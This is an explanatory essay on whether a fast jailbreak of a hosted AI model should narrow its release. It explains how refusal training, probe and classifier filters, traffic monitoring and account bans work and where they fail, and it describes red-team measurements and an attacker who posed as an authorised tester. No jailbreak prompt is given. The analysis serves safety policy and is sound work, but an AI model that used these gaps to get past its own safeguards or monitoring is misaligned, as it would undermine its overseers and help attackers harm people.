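# Should the Ease of Jailbreaking a Released AI Model Limit How Widely It Is Deployed?

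## Jailbreaks, safeguards and the choices in releasing a model

Large AI models can write software, explain chemistry and search code for security flaws. Some of these abilities could help attackers as well as legitimate users, so the companies that build the strongest models, including Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), sell access to them with safeguards on. Safeguards are the measures that keep users from a model's dangerous abilities: training the model to refuse, automated filters, monitoring, account checks and bans. A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. Outsiders often find one within days of a release, and governments, companies and researchers disagree about what should happen next.

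Suppose an outside researcher finds a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards two days after its release, when millions of people already use it, nearly all for ordinary work. The developer can fix the safeguards while keeping the model available, restrict it to customers it has checked, or switch it off for everyone. It may have to choose before anybody knows how much the prompt unlocks. Something similar happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic withdrew the model three days after launching it, following a US government order prompted by a jailbreak report, and restored it on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

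### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A bookshop's chat assistant might be instructed never to give away the ending of a novel. A wording that gets it to reveal the ending of one detective story, and nothing else, is a narrow jailbreak, while a paragraph that gets it to reveal any novel's ending when added before the question is a universal one. "Do Anything Now", a famous universal jailbreak from ChatGPT's early days, was a block of text that users could add to almost any forbidden request. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses it as its example.

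Writers differ on how broadly a jailbreak must work to count as universal. CNAS means one that works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic staff, requires only that the technique work consistently on most of the test questions in one domain, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's test reports also use the single-domain definition, so a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity may be useless for biology.

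Serious attacks take many steps. An attacker with a narrow jailbreak may need a new bypass for each step, while a universal jailbreak works for all of them. CNAS also distinguishes jailbreaks that yield a single answer from those that keep working over a long conversation or while the model carries out a long task by itself. Developers look for all of these through red-teaming, the authorised attempt to break a system's safeguards to test them. A common measure is the time to jailbreak, the hours of skilled effort testers need to find a working bypass.

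### One request on its way through the safeguards

Suppose a user asks Fable 5 for code that breaks into a company's server. The first safeguard is the model's own training. Anthropic has trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests, and it will probably decline one worded this plainly. But the model learned to refuse from examples, so the boundary between what it answers and what it declines is approximate. CNAS treats this as a basic property of machine learning: better training data make the boundary more accurate, but some oddly worded requests will still fall on the wrong side of it.

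Classifiers, which are separate automated systems that flag or block dangerous requests and answers, are meant to catch those wordings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with Fable 5, describes two stages for cybersecurity. First, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while processing text). Anything the probe flags goes to a trained language model, and the combined results of the two determine whether the conversation is blocked.

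The two stages are meant to keep computing costs down. Cunningham and colleagues, who worked out the scheme for weapons questions, explain that a probe needs almost no extra computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. It can also tolerate many false alarms, since a flag only sends the exchange for a closer look. One earlier version used a small language model as the first stage and sent about a tenth of traffic to the second. They also had the classifier read each answer together with the question, because some answers look innocent on their own.

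When the classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's apps, the request goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, and the user gets a notice. Programmers who use Fable 5 through its API, the interface for other software, get a block and a stated reason unless they have set up a fallback themselves. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the November 2026 successor, flagged cybersecurity questions in most applications still go to Opus 4.8, and flagged biology questions go to Opus 5.

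If the user's wording gets past all of these safeguards and the model supplies the code, Anthropic still has a record of the exchange. With the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days so that its staff could look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests. The team behind Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page investigates suspicious activity, bans the accounts involved and uses the findings to improve the classifiers. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of its bans in that period. Monitoring therefore does catch some attackers, but the number of bans doesn't show how many others went unnoticed.

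One successful prompt therefore defeats both refusal training and the classifiers. It also avoids the fallback, which starts only when a classifier fires. The developer still has its records and can still carry out later reviews, ban users, and retrain the classifier against that wording. Anthropic calls this combination of safeguards defence in depth. It says it aims to make the worst jailbreaks take so much time and so many resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

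How much the remaining safeguards help depends on the harm. Breaking into a company network takes many exchanges with the model, which gives reviewers a chance to notice the attack. If an attacker needs only one answer, a ban the next day comes too late. Monitoring also has gaps, because eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no data retention until Anthropic has a replacement monitoring system ready.

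### The safety margin

Cybersecurity is hard to filter because so much of it is dual use, that is, useful for both defence and attack. A defender scans code for flaws in order to fix them, and an attacker runs the same scan. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual use, such as developing exploits (code that turns a flaw into a break-in), is daily work for professional security testers, and its legitimacy depends on who is asking and with whose permission.
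- Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other models or tools can already find.
- Benign use takes in debugging, installing patches and the like.

A classifier with its threshold exactly at the edge of the dangerous classes would miss some dangerous requests, so Anthropic deliberately blocks a band of probably harmless requests as well. This band is the safety margin, and the company made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Users lost some answers as a result, with the safeguards triggering in a little under 5% of sessions on average. The weapons classifier of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of production traffic. The two figures are not directly comparable because a session can hold many exchanges, but they give an idea of how broad Fable 5's safeguards were.

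The margin makes any jailbreak report harder to interpret. In Anthropic's scheme, a minor jailbreak gets an answer from inside the margin, often one the company would have preferred to allow. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets some specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. The wider the margin, the more harmless answers the filter blocks, and the more bypasses outsiders can truthfully report without having reached anything dangerous. A bypass two days after launch may therefore reflect a cautious filter rather than a weak one. But Anthropic sets the margin itself, and a company that wants to keep its product on sale has an interest in finding that a given bypass fell inside it.

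### The ladder of release options

Besides patching, a developer can change who has the model. The options run from the company's own staff to anyone with a computer.

| Rung | Who gets in | What the developer can monitor | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff | Nearly everything | Yes |
| A few partners | Organisations it has picked, under agreement | All traffic, if the model stays on its servers | Yes, unless partners hold the files |
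| Vetted access | Users whose identity and purpose it has checked, often with fewer safeguards | Traffic tied to a known person or firm | Yes, user by user |
| General release | Anyone who signs up, with safeguards on | Traffic and accounts, with less certainty about who is behind them | Yes, at a high cost to ordinary users |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model's files | Nothing, once the files run elsewhere | No |

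In a staged rollout, the developer widens access in steps, with testing or monitoring between them. A developer can also offer one model at two levels of access at once. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, only to vetted partners that defend critical software. A developer choosing levels of access is therefore also choosing safeguards for each group of users.

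Even a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can only partly undo a release. Withdrawing access stops future use but doesn't recover the answers users already have. The model's files can also leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) records that Stability AI began the 2022 release of its image generator Stable Diffusion with a version on its own servers, and that the files leaked 12 days later.

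The sharpest difference between release options is between closed and open-weight models. The Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy (CTC at West Point) describes it as a difference in control. In its account, the developer of a closed model can update it, restrict it, withdraw it and see who uses it for what, while nobody can recall an open-weight model. Users of open weights can also remove the built-in safeguards by training the model further, as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes, so they do not need a jailbreak prompt. Before publishing weights, a developer therefore has to assess what the model can do without safeguards, as well as its marginal risk, meaning the risk the release adds beyond that of similar tools already available.

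### From GPT-2 to hosted models

The idea of releasing a model in stages goes back to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and declined to publish in full. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited concerns about uses such as fake news, impersonation and automated spam, and offered a much smaller version instead. The label "staged release" appeared only in May, when, as MIT Technology Review reported, the company revised its refusal. OpenAI released four sizes over nine months, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

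Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe what OpenAI did between its staged releases of GPT-2. It formed partnerships with four research institutions to study misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text, and it monitored forums used by people with a record of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse but almost no one acting on it, though state-backed groups are hard to observe. Meanwhile, students elsewhere had rebuilt GPT-2, and one group published its copy. OpenAI's May release decision had already taken into account that many others could by then train a model as good as the one it was releasing, which is an early case of reasoning from marginal risk.

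OpenAI published model files at every step of that release, so it could not take back the three sizes already out. It could still decide whether to release the largest model, and it said in August that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could change its plan.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argues for letting people use a model without giving them the model file. Anyone who receives the file can alter it and pass it on. A developer that keeps the file on its own servers can vet users, monitor their queries, block those who break the rules and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Shevlane adds that controls on use do little without controls on modification and copying, since users could otherwise remove the restrictions.

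Solaiman's 2023 paper arranged the options for releasing a model into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. According to the paper, more openness lets more outsiders audit and study a system and spreads power more widely, but weakens control over misuse. Who should pick the early users is a separate problem. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed leaving that choice to a neutral board, partly so that testers would not fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

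For models that stay on the developer's servers, "staged release" has since become a loose term. The forum post *Staged release* uses the term for releasing a weaker version first, releasing to a small number of users first, or launching without certain functions. It says the practice probably did little good while each model was only slightly better than the last and none was dangerous, but would likely matter more once modest advances could enable catastrophic misuse. Anthropic now describes Mythos-class models as having reached a threshold of significant risk.

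### Three answers to a fast bypass

A developer can narrow access to a hosted model after a jailbreak, but people disagree about whether developers should do so.

One answer is that a fast bypass should narrow access. The safeguards were the condition for releasing the model to the public. If an outsider gets past them in two days, that condition is no longer met, and the developer should move to the next more restricted level of access until it fixes them.

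The opposite view is that ease of jailbreaking should not limit deployment, because every model can be bypassed. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. The company wrote that perfect resistance does not seem possible for any provider today, and that a rule that recalled models over narrow jailbreaks would stop essentially all new releases across the industry.

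CNAS accepts that new jailbreaks will keep appearing and would match the response to the danger of what each one unlocks, from a patch to ending public access. The usual measure of that danger is capability gain, also called uplift, which is what a jailbroken model lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. Anthropic also relies on this argument when it says in its statement that other public models could find the same software flaws. If capability gain is what counts, developers may only need to patch a bypass that took an hour to find but have reason to withdraw the model over one that took expert testers a month.

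## The arguments for and against letting a fast bypass limit access

The time it took to find a bypass does not settle how much damage it can do. That also depends on how many attackers use it, how many of them the developer stops, what the unlocked model adds to their existing tools, and what an attack costs its victims. A short formula keeps these quantities apart. For a model that stays on the developer's servers, the harm that a year of general release adds over a year of vetted access is roughly

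M × b × (1 − d) × g × L

- M is the number of would-be attackers whom general release lets in and vetting would keep out.
- b is the share of them who get past the safeguards.
- d is the share of those whom the developer catches in time, so 1 − d is the share it misses.
- g is the capability gain, here the amount by which the jailbroken model raises an attacker's chance of carrying out a serious attack.
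- L is the average loss from one such attack.

In an invented example, 5% of 1,000 would-be attackers get past the safeguards, and the developer catches half of those 50 in time. The model raises the other 25 attackers' chance of a serious attack by two percentage points each, which adds half an attack a year on average. At $100 million per attack, the added harm is $50 million a year. If somebody publishes the bypass and the share who get past the safeguards rises to 80%, the developer misses 400 attackers. They carry out eight extra attacks a year on average, and the added harm rises to $800 million a year.

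Suppose general access is worth $200 million a year more to everyone else than vetted access would be. With the other values fixed, each percentage point on b adds $10 million of harm, so the developer should keep the model generally available if b is below 0.2 and narrow access if it is above. If g is zero, b does not matter, because attackers gain nothing by bypassing the safeguards.

By the same arithmetic, pausing general access until the published bypass is fixed and then restoring it is better than either leaving the model open or withdrawing it permanently. If the fix takes two weeks, leaving the model open in the meantime would cause about $31 million of harm and bring $8 million of benefit. A pause has other drawbacks, though. For example, customers may stop relying on a product that could become unavailable without warning.

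### What the formula leaves out

The average loss from a serious attack, L, can obscure the risk of rare disasters. If one serious attack in ten thousand caused $1 trillion of damage, that alone would double L, and nobody could have learned the rate from past attacks. Someone who worries mainly about a rare disaster, such as an engineered pandemic, may therefore want to restrict access even when the average loss looks small.

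The formula also treats attacks as separate events, but a published bypass makes them cluster. Hundreds of people may try the same technique in the same week, perhaps against the same widely used software, while the people who would respond to one attack are busy with another. Publication may also raise M by attracting more attackers, and lower d by overwhelming the developer's reviewers. Eight attacks in a week could then do far more than eight times the harm of one.

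Another problem is that nobody can measure most of the inputs. Some papers use more elaborate versions of the same calculation. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) calculates expected harm separately for each route of attack and weights it by how exposed that route is under a given form of release. It also sorts attackers into five tiers, from low-skilled crowds to state-level teams, whereas a single M lumps them together. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses four similar factors: the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage per attack. None of the four dominates its estimates of added risk, and it advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

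Inferring b from a red-team result is especially shaky. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes that testers try to get a representative set of harmful requests past the safeguards, while the developer plots how many each tester has completed against the time spent. The developer then adjusts these curves for other safeguards, such as account bans, and extrapolates. However, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that although red-teaming can measure how difficult a dangerous ability is to reach, relating that difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

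The $200 million is also a guess. Virginia Business reported that Anthropic has described Fable 5 as a model that hundreds of millions of people use. That works out to at most a dollar or two per user each year, so the true benefit could be many times higher. The formula is therefore useful for seeing which quantity people disagree about, but not for calculating an answer.

### Counting a weak safeguard as no safeguard

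Some people would disregard any safeguard that can be bypassed within days, and release only what would be safe without it. *Illusory Safety* (2025), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model with its safeguards disabled as the original's "evil twin", which is "equally capable, but with no ethical or legal bounds". FAR.AI was describing retrained models, but a reliable universal jailbreak gives an attacker nearly the same thing. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI asks companies to report tests of their models both with and without safeguards. It argues that without the tests that leave safeguards out, nobody can assess how much risk would follow if the safeguards failed.

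Ignoring the safeguards means setting b to 1 and d to 0 in the formula. The added harm is then $2 billion, and general release is worth it only if g is below 0.002, a tenth of the value assumed above.

An advantage of this rule is that the developer does not need to estimate b. One forum post can raise b from 0.05 to 0.8 overnight, and a developer that approved a release based on the lower number will find out too late. The rule also fits open-weight models well, because for them b really is close to 1 and d is close to 0. A commentary in Lawfare, an online journal of law and national security, concludes that the threshold for releasing a capable open model "may be prohibitively high".

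The rule is too strict for hosted models. A researcher who needed two days to find a bypass, and who told only the developer, has shown that b is above zero, but this is far from showing that it is 1. The developer can still read the traffic and ban accounts. And if no company can build a model that resists every bypass, a strict version of the rule denies the public every model with a substantial capability gain. That may be right where L is enormous, as with biological weapons, but it is much harder to defend for bugs in web software.

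### Raising the cost of an attack

Developers mostly argue that imperfect safeguards still make attacks slower, more expensive and easier to spot. Anthropic tries to make jailbreaks "either narrow ... or very expensive to produce", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). For chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic's 2025 standard was to put "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm, and it wrote that it expected new weaknesses to emerge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps, and OpenAI puts barriers along the whole chain so that completing one step is not enough.

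When an attack has several steps, it can matter a great deal whether one bypass works for all of them. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker has an even chance of getting past the safeguards with each new bypass. If every step needs its own bypass, about 3% of attackers complete all five. If one universal jailbreak works for every step, half of them do. So a narrow bypass found in an afternoon may barely change b for the whole attack, while a universal one that took a month to find may change it a lot. The 3% is too low, because it treats the steps as independent, and a person who can get past one filter is probably better than average at getting past the next.

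Catching more attackers also reduces the added harm. If the bypass is public and b is 0.8, a developer that caught seven in eight attackers instead of one in two would bring the added harm back down to $200 million.

But d may be low for work that looks legitimate. Tom Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) describes a hacker of limited skill who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies while posing as an authorised tester. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. Uren concludes that nobody can tell criminal hacking from honest security work without knowing what the user intends, not that safeguards are useless. Vetted access supplies some of that context, because somebody has asked who the user is and whose systems they are testing.

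### Marginal risk and the creeping baseline

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that analysts should assess marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what already exists, and they set out six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that the model adds risk, asks how easily new defences could deal with it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

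They also tried the method on two cases. They found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had free tools for that. The models added considerable risk in faked sexual images of real people, because they made convincing fakes far easier for non-experts to produce. The finding on software flaws dates from February 2024 and may not hold for current models. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* reports that Mozilla said its Firefox team used Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model from earlier in 2026, to identify 271 vulnerabilities in the browser.

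Kapoor and colleagues' reasoning about the marginal risk of open weights also applies to jailbreaks. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks represents marginal risk as capability gain, g, and if g is zero, the scoring ends, however easy the bypass was. One of the company's examples is Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw before anyone else would have given attackers something valuable, but one that finds it today gives them nothing, since every scanner detects it. The rating drops "because the baseline moved", even though the model did the same thing in both cases.

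Critics also worry about a moving baseline. A developer can compare its model with a world that has no modern AI, or with one that already contains the riskiest models on the market, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) call marginal risk a generally sensible approach, but they also find provisions in some companies' safety frameworks that let a company relax its safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

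In an example of this creep using the invented values, five developers release models in turn, and each model adds 0.4 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success over the one before. With b at 0.8 and d at 0.5, each release adds $160 million of harm. That is below the $200 million benefit, so each developer goes ahead, and together they add $800 million of harm. The total may still be worth accepting if the benefits grow at the same rate, but often they won't, because a user who already has four capable models gains less from the fifth. A developer can justify almost any release if it measures harm against the latest rival model and benefit against having no AI at all.

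The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this "risk creep", but it also warns that fixed historical baselines could hold back careful developers while less careful ones carry on. Each baseline probably suits a different decision. A company deciding whether to switch off its model this week needs to know what attackers would use instead, including rivals' models. A government deciding how much risk to allow from the whole industry has to measure from a fixed point to see the total.

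Marginal risk alone cannot determine whether a model should be released. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks or account for what is lost by withholding a model, and that it misses dangers nobody has thought of yet. They also warn against assuming that closed models are inherently safer, because their safeguards can fail too. Assessing marginal risk also requires comparing a model with existing tools, which most evaluations still do not do systematically, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

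### The case for public availability

Security professionals most often argue that defenders need these models. In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Joshua Saxe claims that defenders were losing long before AI. During his career, the testers companies hired to break into their networks succeeded "to an alarming degree". He argues that attackers who can already get in gain little from more flaws. If a shortage of flaws had been holding them back, he says, break-ins should have surged once AI tools arrived, and he had seen no surge by June 2026. Defenders, however, might eventually have a hundred AI agents working for every human engineer. Saxe therefore thinks that g is small and the benefit large, but he would support locking down a model if the evidence changed.

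He also points out that officials and others feared strong encryption in the 1990s and, later, Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins. In his account, the argument that openness helps defenders won each time because it was correct. The transitions were rougher than this suggests. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who also favour openness, recall in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that for a while 15-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites and search engines offline.

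The 271 flaws Mozilla found show how much a defender can do with such a model, but Mozilla was using a restricted one. The case for general release has to rest on the many defenders whom vetting would miss. *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026), an essay on Schneier on Security, calls early access for the biggest software vendors sensible but points out that it leaves out industrial control systems and the software inside medical devices. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* adds the developers of open-source software, which much of the world's other software depends on. Peter Swire, a former White House adviser, told Scientific American that American security also suffers if banks in allied countries lack the best tools, because attackers can enter US systems through a weaker partner abroad.

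Defenders' work adds to the $200 million, and each flaw they fix also lowers attackers' chance of success, even for attackers who never use the model. OpenAI gives this as a reason for broad access to GPT-5.6, which in OpenAI's tests was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. The company still reserves the most sensitive abilities for trusted users. Patching a bypass can also hurt defenders. Axios reported that Katie Moussouris, a security executive who saw Amazon's findings on Fable 5, said any fix for that bypass would make the model less useful to defenders.

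Another argument is that restricting the best models to vetted users gives whoever does the vetting influence over every firm and researcher that applies. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that because open models trail the best closed ones by months, a government serious about keeping an ability out of circulation would have to license releases, restrict open weights and perhaps limit ordinary paid access. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this to end in a "permanent expansion of government powers" over what people may build and publish. Companies can also misuse their control over access. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Anthropic at first switched Fable 5 users to a weaker model without telling them when it suspected distillation, which means training another model on Fable 5's answers. After researchers objected, Anthropic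 apologised and made the switch visible.

The formula has no term for any of this, but treating it as zero would be a mistake. How much it should weigh depends on the restriction. Two weeks of vetted access while engineers repair a classifier concentrates very little power, while an open-ended licensing system that officials can tighten whenever they like concentrates a lot.

Advocates of wide release also say that wide use exposes faults. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that some dangerous abilities may become apparent only once a model is broadly available. OpenAI says it starts with strict safeguards and adjusts them as it learns from real use. The need to find faults is a good argument for giving outsiders access, but a weaker one for giving everyone access on the same day. The people who discover a dangerous ability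 after a general release may also include attackers.

### Open-weight models and the value of delay

The last argument for availability is that restriction is futile. Uren calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" because open-weight models are catching up. According to an article in Just Security, Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American frontier models within months, partly through distillation. Once an open model offers the same help, g for the restricted model falls to zero and restricting it protects nobody.

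Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why abilities spread even when nobody leaks or publishes anything. Chips and algorithms improve, so the same performance costs less to reach each year, which they call the access effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements also give a better model to anyone who keeps spending the same amount, which they call the performance effect. So the biggest spenders usually reach a dangerous ability first, and by the time others reach it, the leaders have stronger models.

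The best reply to the futility argument depends on the gap between those two moments. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this gap an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Toner agrees that nobody can contain a fixed level of ability for long and thinks that trying would be ineffective and oppressive, but she doesn't think this settles the matter, because the danger remains. She suggests using the time for measures such as helping power and water companies rework their security, building the newest models into defensive software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Developers can lengthen the buffer by keeping frontier models private for a while, and better forecasts can lengthen it by letting people start preparing sooner.

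Suppose open models will match the restricted one in six months. With the bypass public, limiting access to vetted users for those six months avoids $400 million of harm and gives up $100 million of benefit. This assumes that the attackers whom vetting keeps out abandon their attacks. If they wait for the open model instead, the delay only postpones the harm, unless defenders have improved their defenses in the meantime.

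The buffer may be longer than the release dates suggest. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* points out that far fewer people have the hardware to run a model of that size than can download it. Even Kapoor and Narayanan, who want governments to put their effort into resilience, accept that restricting access might help in the short run.

The reply fails when preparation takes longer than the delay, which is a serious possibility in cybersecurity. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* cites Anthropic's view that securing critical infrastructure may take years, while frontier models advance over months. IAPS reports that many systems stay unpatched for months or years. Aspen Digital, reviewing the months since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, finds that the new models sped up the discovery of flaws but not their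 repair. A delay has little benefit if it produces a longer list of known flaws that remain unrepaired.

The developer's head start can fail in other ways. Toner worries about several new threats arriving at once, or about a new technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. People can also get around access restrictions. Just Security reports that at least one group got into Mythos without permission through one of Anthropic's vendors. Pilz and colleagues add that a lead in AI is little help where attack is inherently easier than defence. They suggest that even a very capable protein model may not find cures for toxic agents designed with a weaker one. Physical measures such as DNA screening could still help, but the developer's head start would help less, and Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to limit the spread of such abilities altogether.

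### Which arguments depend on the speed of the bypass

Most of the arguments for availability would be just as strong if the bypass had taken a year to find. Small hospitals and open-source developers would need the tools just as much. Licensing would concentrate as much power, and open-weight developers would be no further behind. The capability gain would be the same, since it depends on what the bypass unlocks.

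A fast bypass weakens the claim that safeguards make attacks difficult, because it raises the likely value of b. How much it weakens the claim depends on whether other people can repeat the bypass and how many steps of an attack it covers. Most of the claim still holds if the bypass is narrow and known to only one researcher. If a universal bypass is posted on a public forum, the remaining protection comes mainly from monitoring and bans.

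The fast bypass gives mixed support to the argument from wide use. Outsiders found in two days something that the developer's testers had missed, which shows that outside scrutiny works. It also shows that the testing was worse than the developer believed. The forum post *Staged release* argues that starting with a few users matters most for companies that are bad at assessing risk and preventing misuse, and is unnecessary for companies that do both well. A fast bypass is some evidence of which kind of company the developer is.

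A fast bypass also shortens the adaptation buffer. A developer that offers a dangerous model to everyone relies on its safeguards to block access to the dangerous capability. If the safeguards fail in two days and the technique spreads, attackers get that capability immediately, and defenders lose the months they would have had to prepare before an open model caught up.

Marginal risk is still the best argument against limiting access because of a fast bypass, but a developer that uses it must also justify its safeguards. Anthropic accepted frequent interruptions to ordinary work on Fable 5 to keep certain abilities from the public. Those interruptions were hard to justify if the abilities add nothing to what attackers already have, but if they add a lot, a way around the safeguards matters. Anthropic can defend the interruptions and also say the bypass added little risk only if the bypass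 stayed inside the safety margin.

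## How long red-teamers take to get past safeguards

The share of attackers who get past a model's safeguards depends partly on how hard it is to find a working bypass. Developers try to measure this difficulty before release, often by timing how long red-teamers take to jailbreak the model. In 2026, some testers found universal jailbreaks within hours, while others worked for more than a thousand hours without finding one. The tests involved different models and safeguards, but they also differed in the testers' skill, what the testers could see and what they counted as success.

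### How a test works

The developer starts by writing tasks that the safeguards should block. For Fable 5, Anthropic used realistic attacks such as writing ransomware, exploiting a software flaw and breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that its older models could usually complete, so a tester's failure was probably due to the safeguards rather than the model's lack of ability.

The testers may be specialist firms under contract or members of the public in a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting weaknesses. Governments also test models. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a team that attacks models from most of the leading developers.

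Testers with black-box access see only what a customer sees, while those with grey-box access also see some of the safeguards' workings. When AISI tested GPT-5.6, OpenAI let it read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policies, and showed it in real time how the classifiers labelled each message. Real attackers have none of this. Participants in Anthropic's bug bounty had less freedom than an ordinary paying programmer. They had no API access, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they could not return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. A criminal may therefore need longer than AISI did to get past the same safeguards, and less time than the bounty participants did.

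Measuring this also requires deciding what counts as success. A lenient test counts a single harmful answer, while a strict one requires the same technique to work throughout a whole attack without making the model less capable. OpenAI checked for this loss of capability using CyberGym, a set of tasks based on real software flaws. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the GPT-5.6 family, solved 83.6% of the tasks without a jailbreak and 83.0% under the best universal jailbreak that OpenAI's automated search had found, so the jailbreak barely reduced its capability. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10.0% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

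Graders can disagree widely about the same answers. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) had five AI models from different companies judge 6,840 apparent jailbreaks of Anthropic's models. The share judged harmful ranged from 20.0% to 66.5%, depending on the judge. If the test had used a single judge, the choice of judge could have more than tripled the number of jailbreaks reported. Franco counted only those that at least four of the five judges confirmed.

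Hours of effort also differ from days since launch. Ten testers working an eight-hour day put in 80 hours. If 5,000 users each spend an hour attacking a new model on its first day, they put in 5,000 hours. A bypass that appears two days after launch may have taken one expert an afternoon or a crowd several thousand hours, and it's impossible to tell which from the date alone.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

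AISI has used the time its own team needs to get past safeguards as a rough measure of their strength. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the team had broken every system it had tested. Between two models released six months apart, however, the time needed rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours, a roughly 40-fold increase.

Part of that gap comes from the attackers' starting point. The team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes leave out the work someone once put into finding it. The seven hours presumably include much more searching, so the two figures measure somewhat different things. The increase is still progress, because the known attack was no longer enough. Davies, who works at AISI, called time a "pretty rough metric" and said the team was looking for better ones.

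The differences between kinds of request were almost as large. On one model, AISI needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Davies explained that companies had built extra defences against a narrow set of dangerous requests and had done much less about the rest. A company can therefore truthfully report strong safeguards while people are still getting embarrassing answers from its model.

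Times also varied between companies, from about 30 minutes to about five hours for their latest models. Open-weight models had improved far less and, according to the summary published with the talk, were 15 times easier to compromise than closed models.

AISI and Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, compared how well models resisted attacks in one such competition with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores did slightly better, but differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R-squared = 0.097). GPQA is an imperfect measure of capability, as Davies acknowledged, but the result gives little reason to expect jailbreaks to disappear as models improve. It also fits the view that safeguards get stronger when companies spend money on them.

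Davies also warned that attackers improve along with defenders. AISI published a new automated attack method in February 2026 that made jailbreaks easier to find, according to CNAS. If the testers get better, a model that takes seven hours to break in 2026 has stronger safeguards than one that took seven hours in 2025, and comparing the times would understate how much safeguards have improved.

### What testers found in 2026

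CNAS reports that Anthropic's January study of Cunningham and colleagues' new classifiers for weapons questions found no universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts, though testers did find narrower ones.

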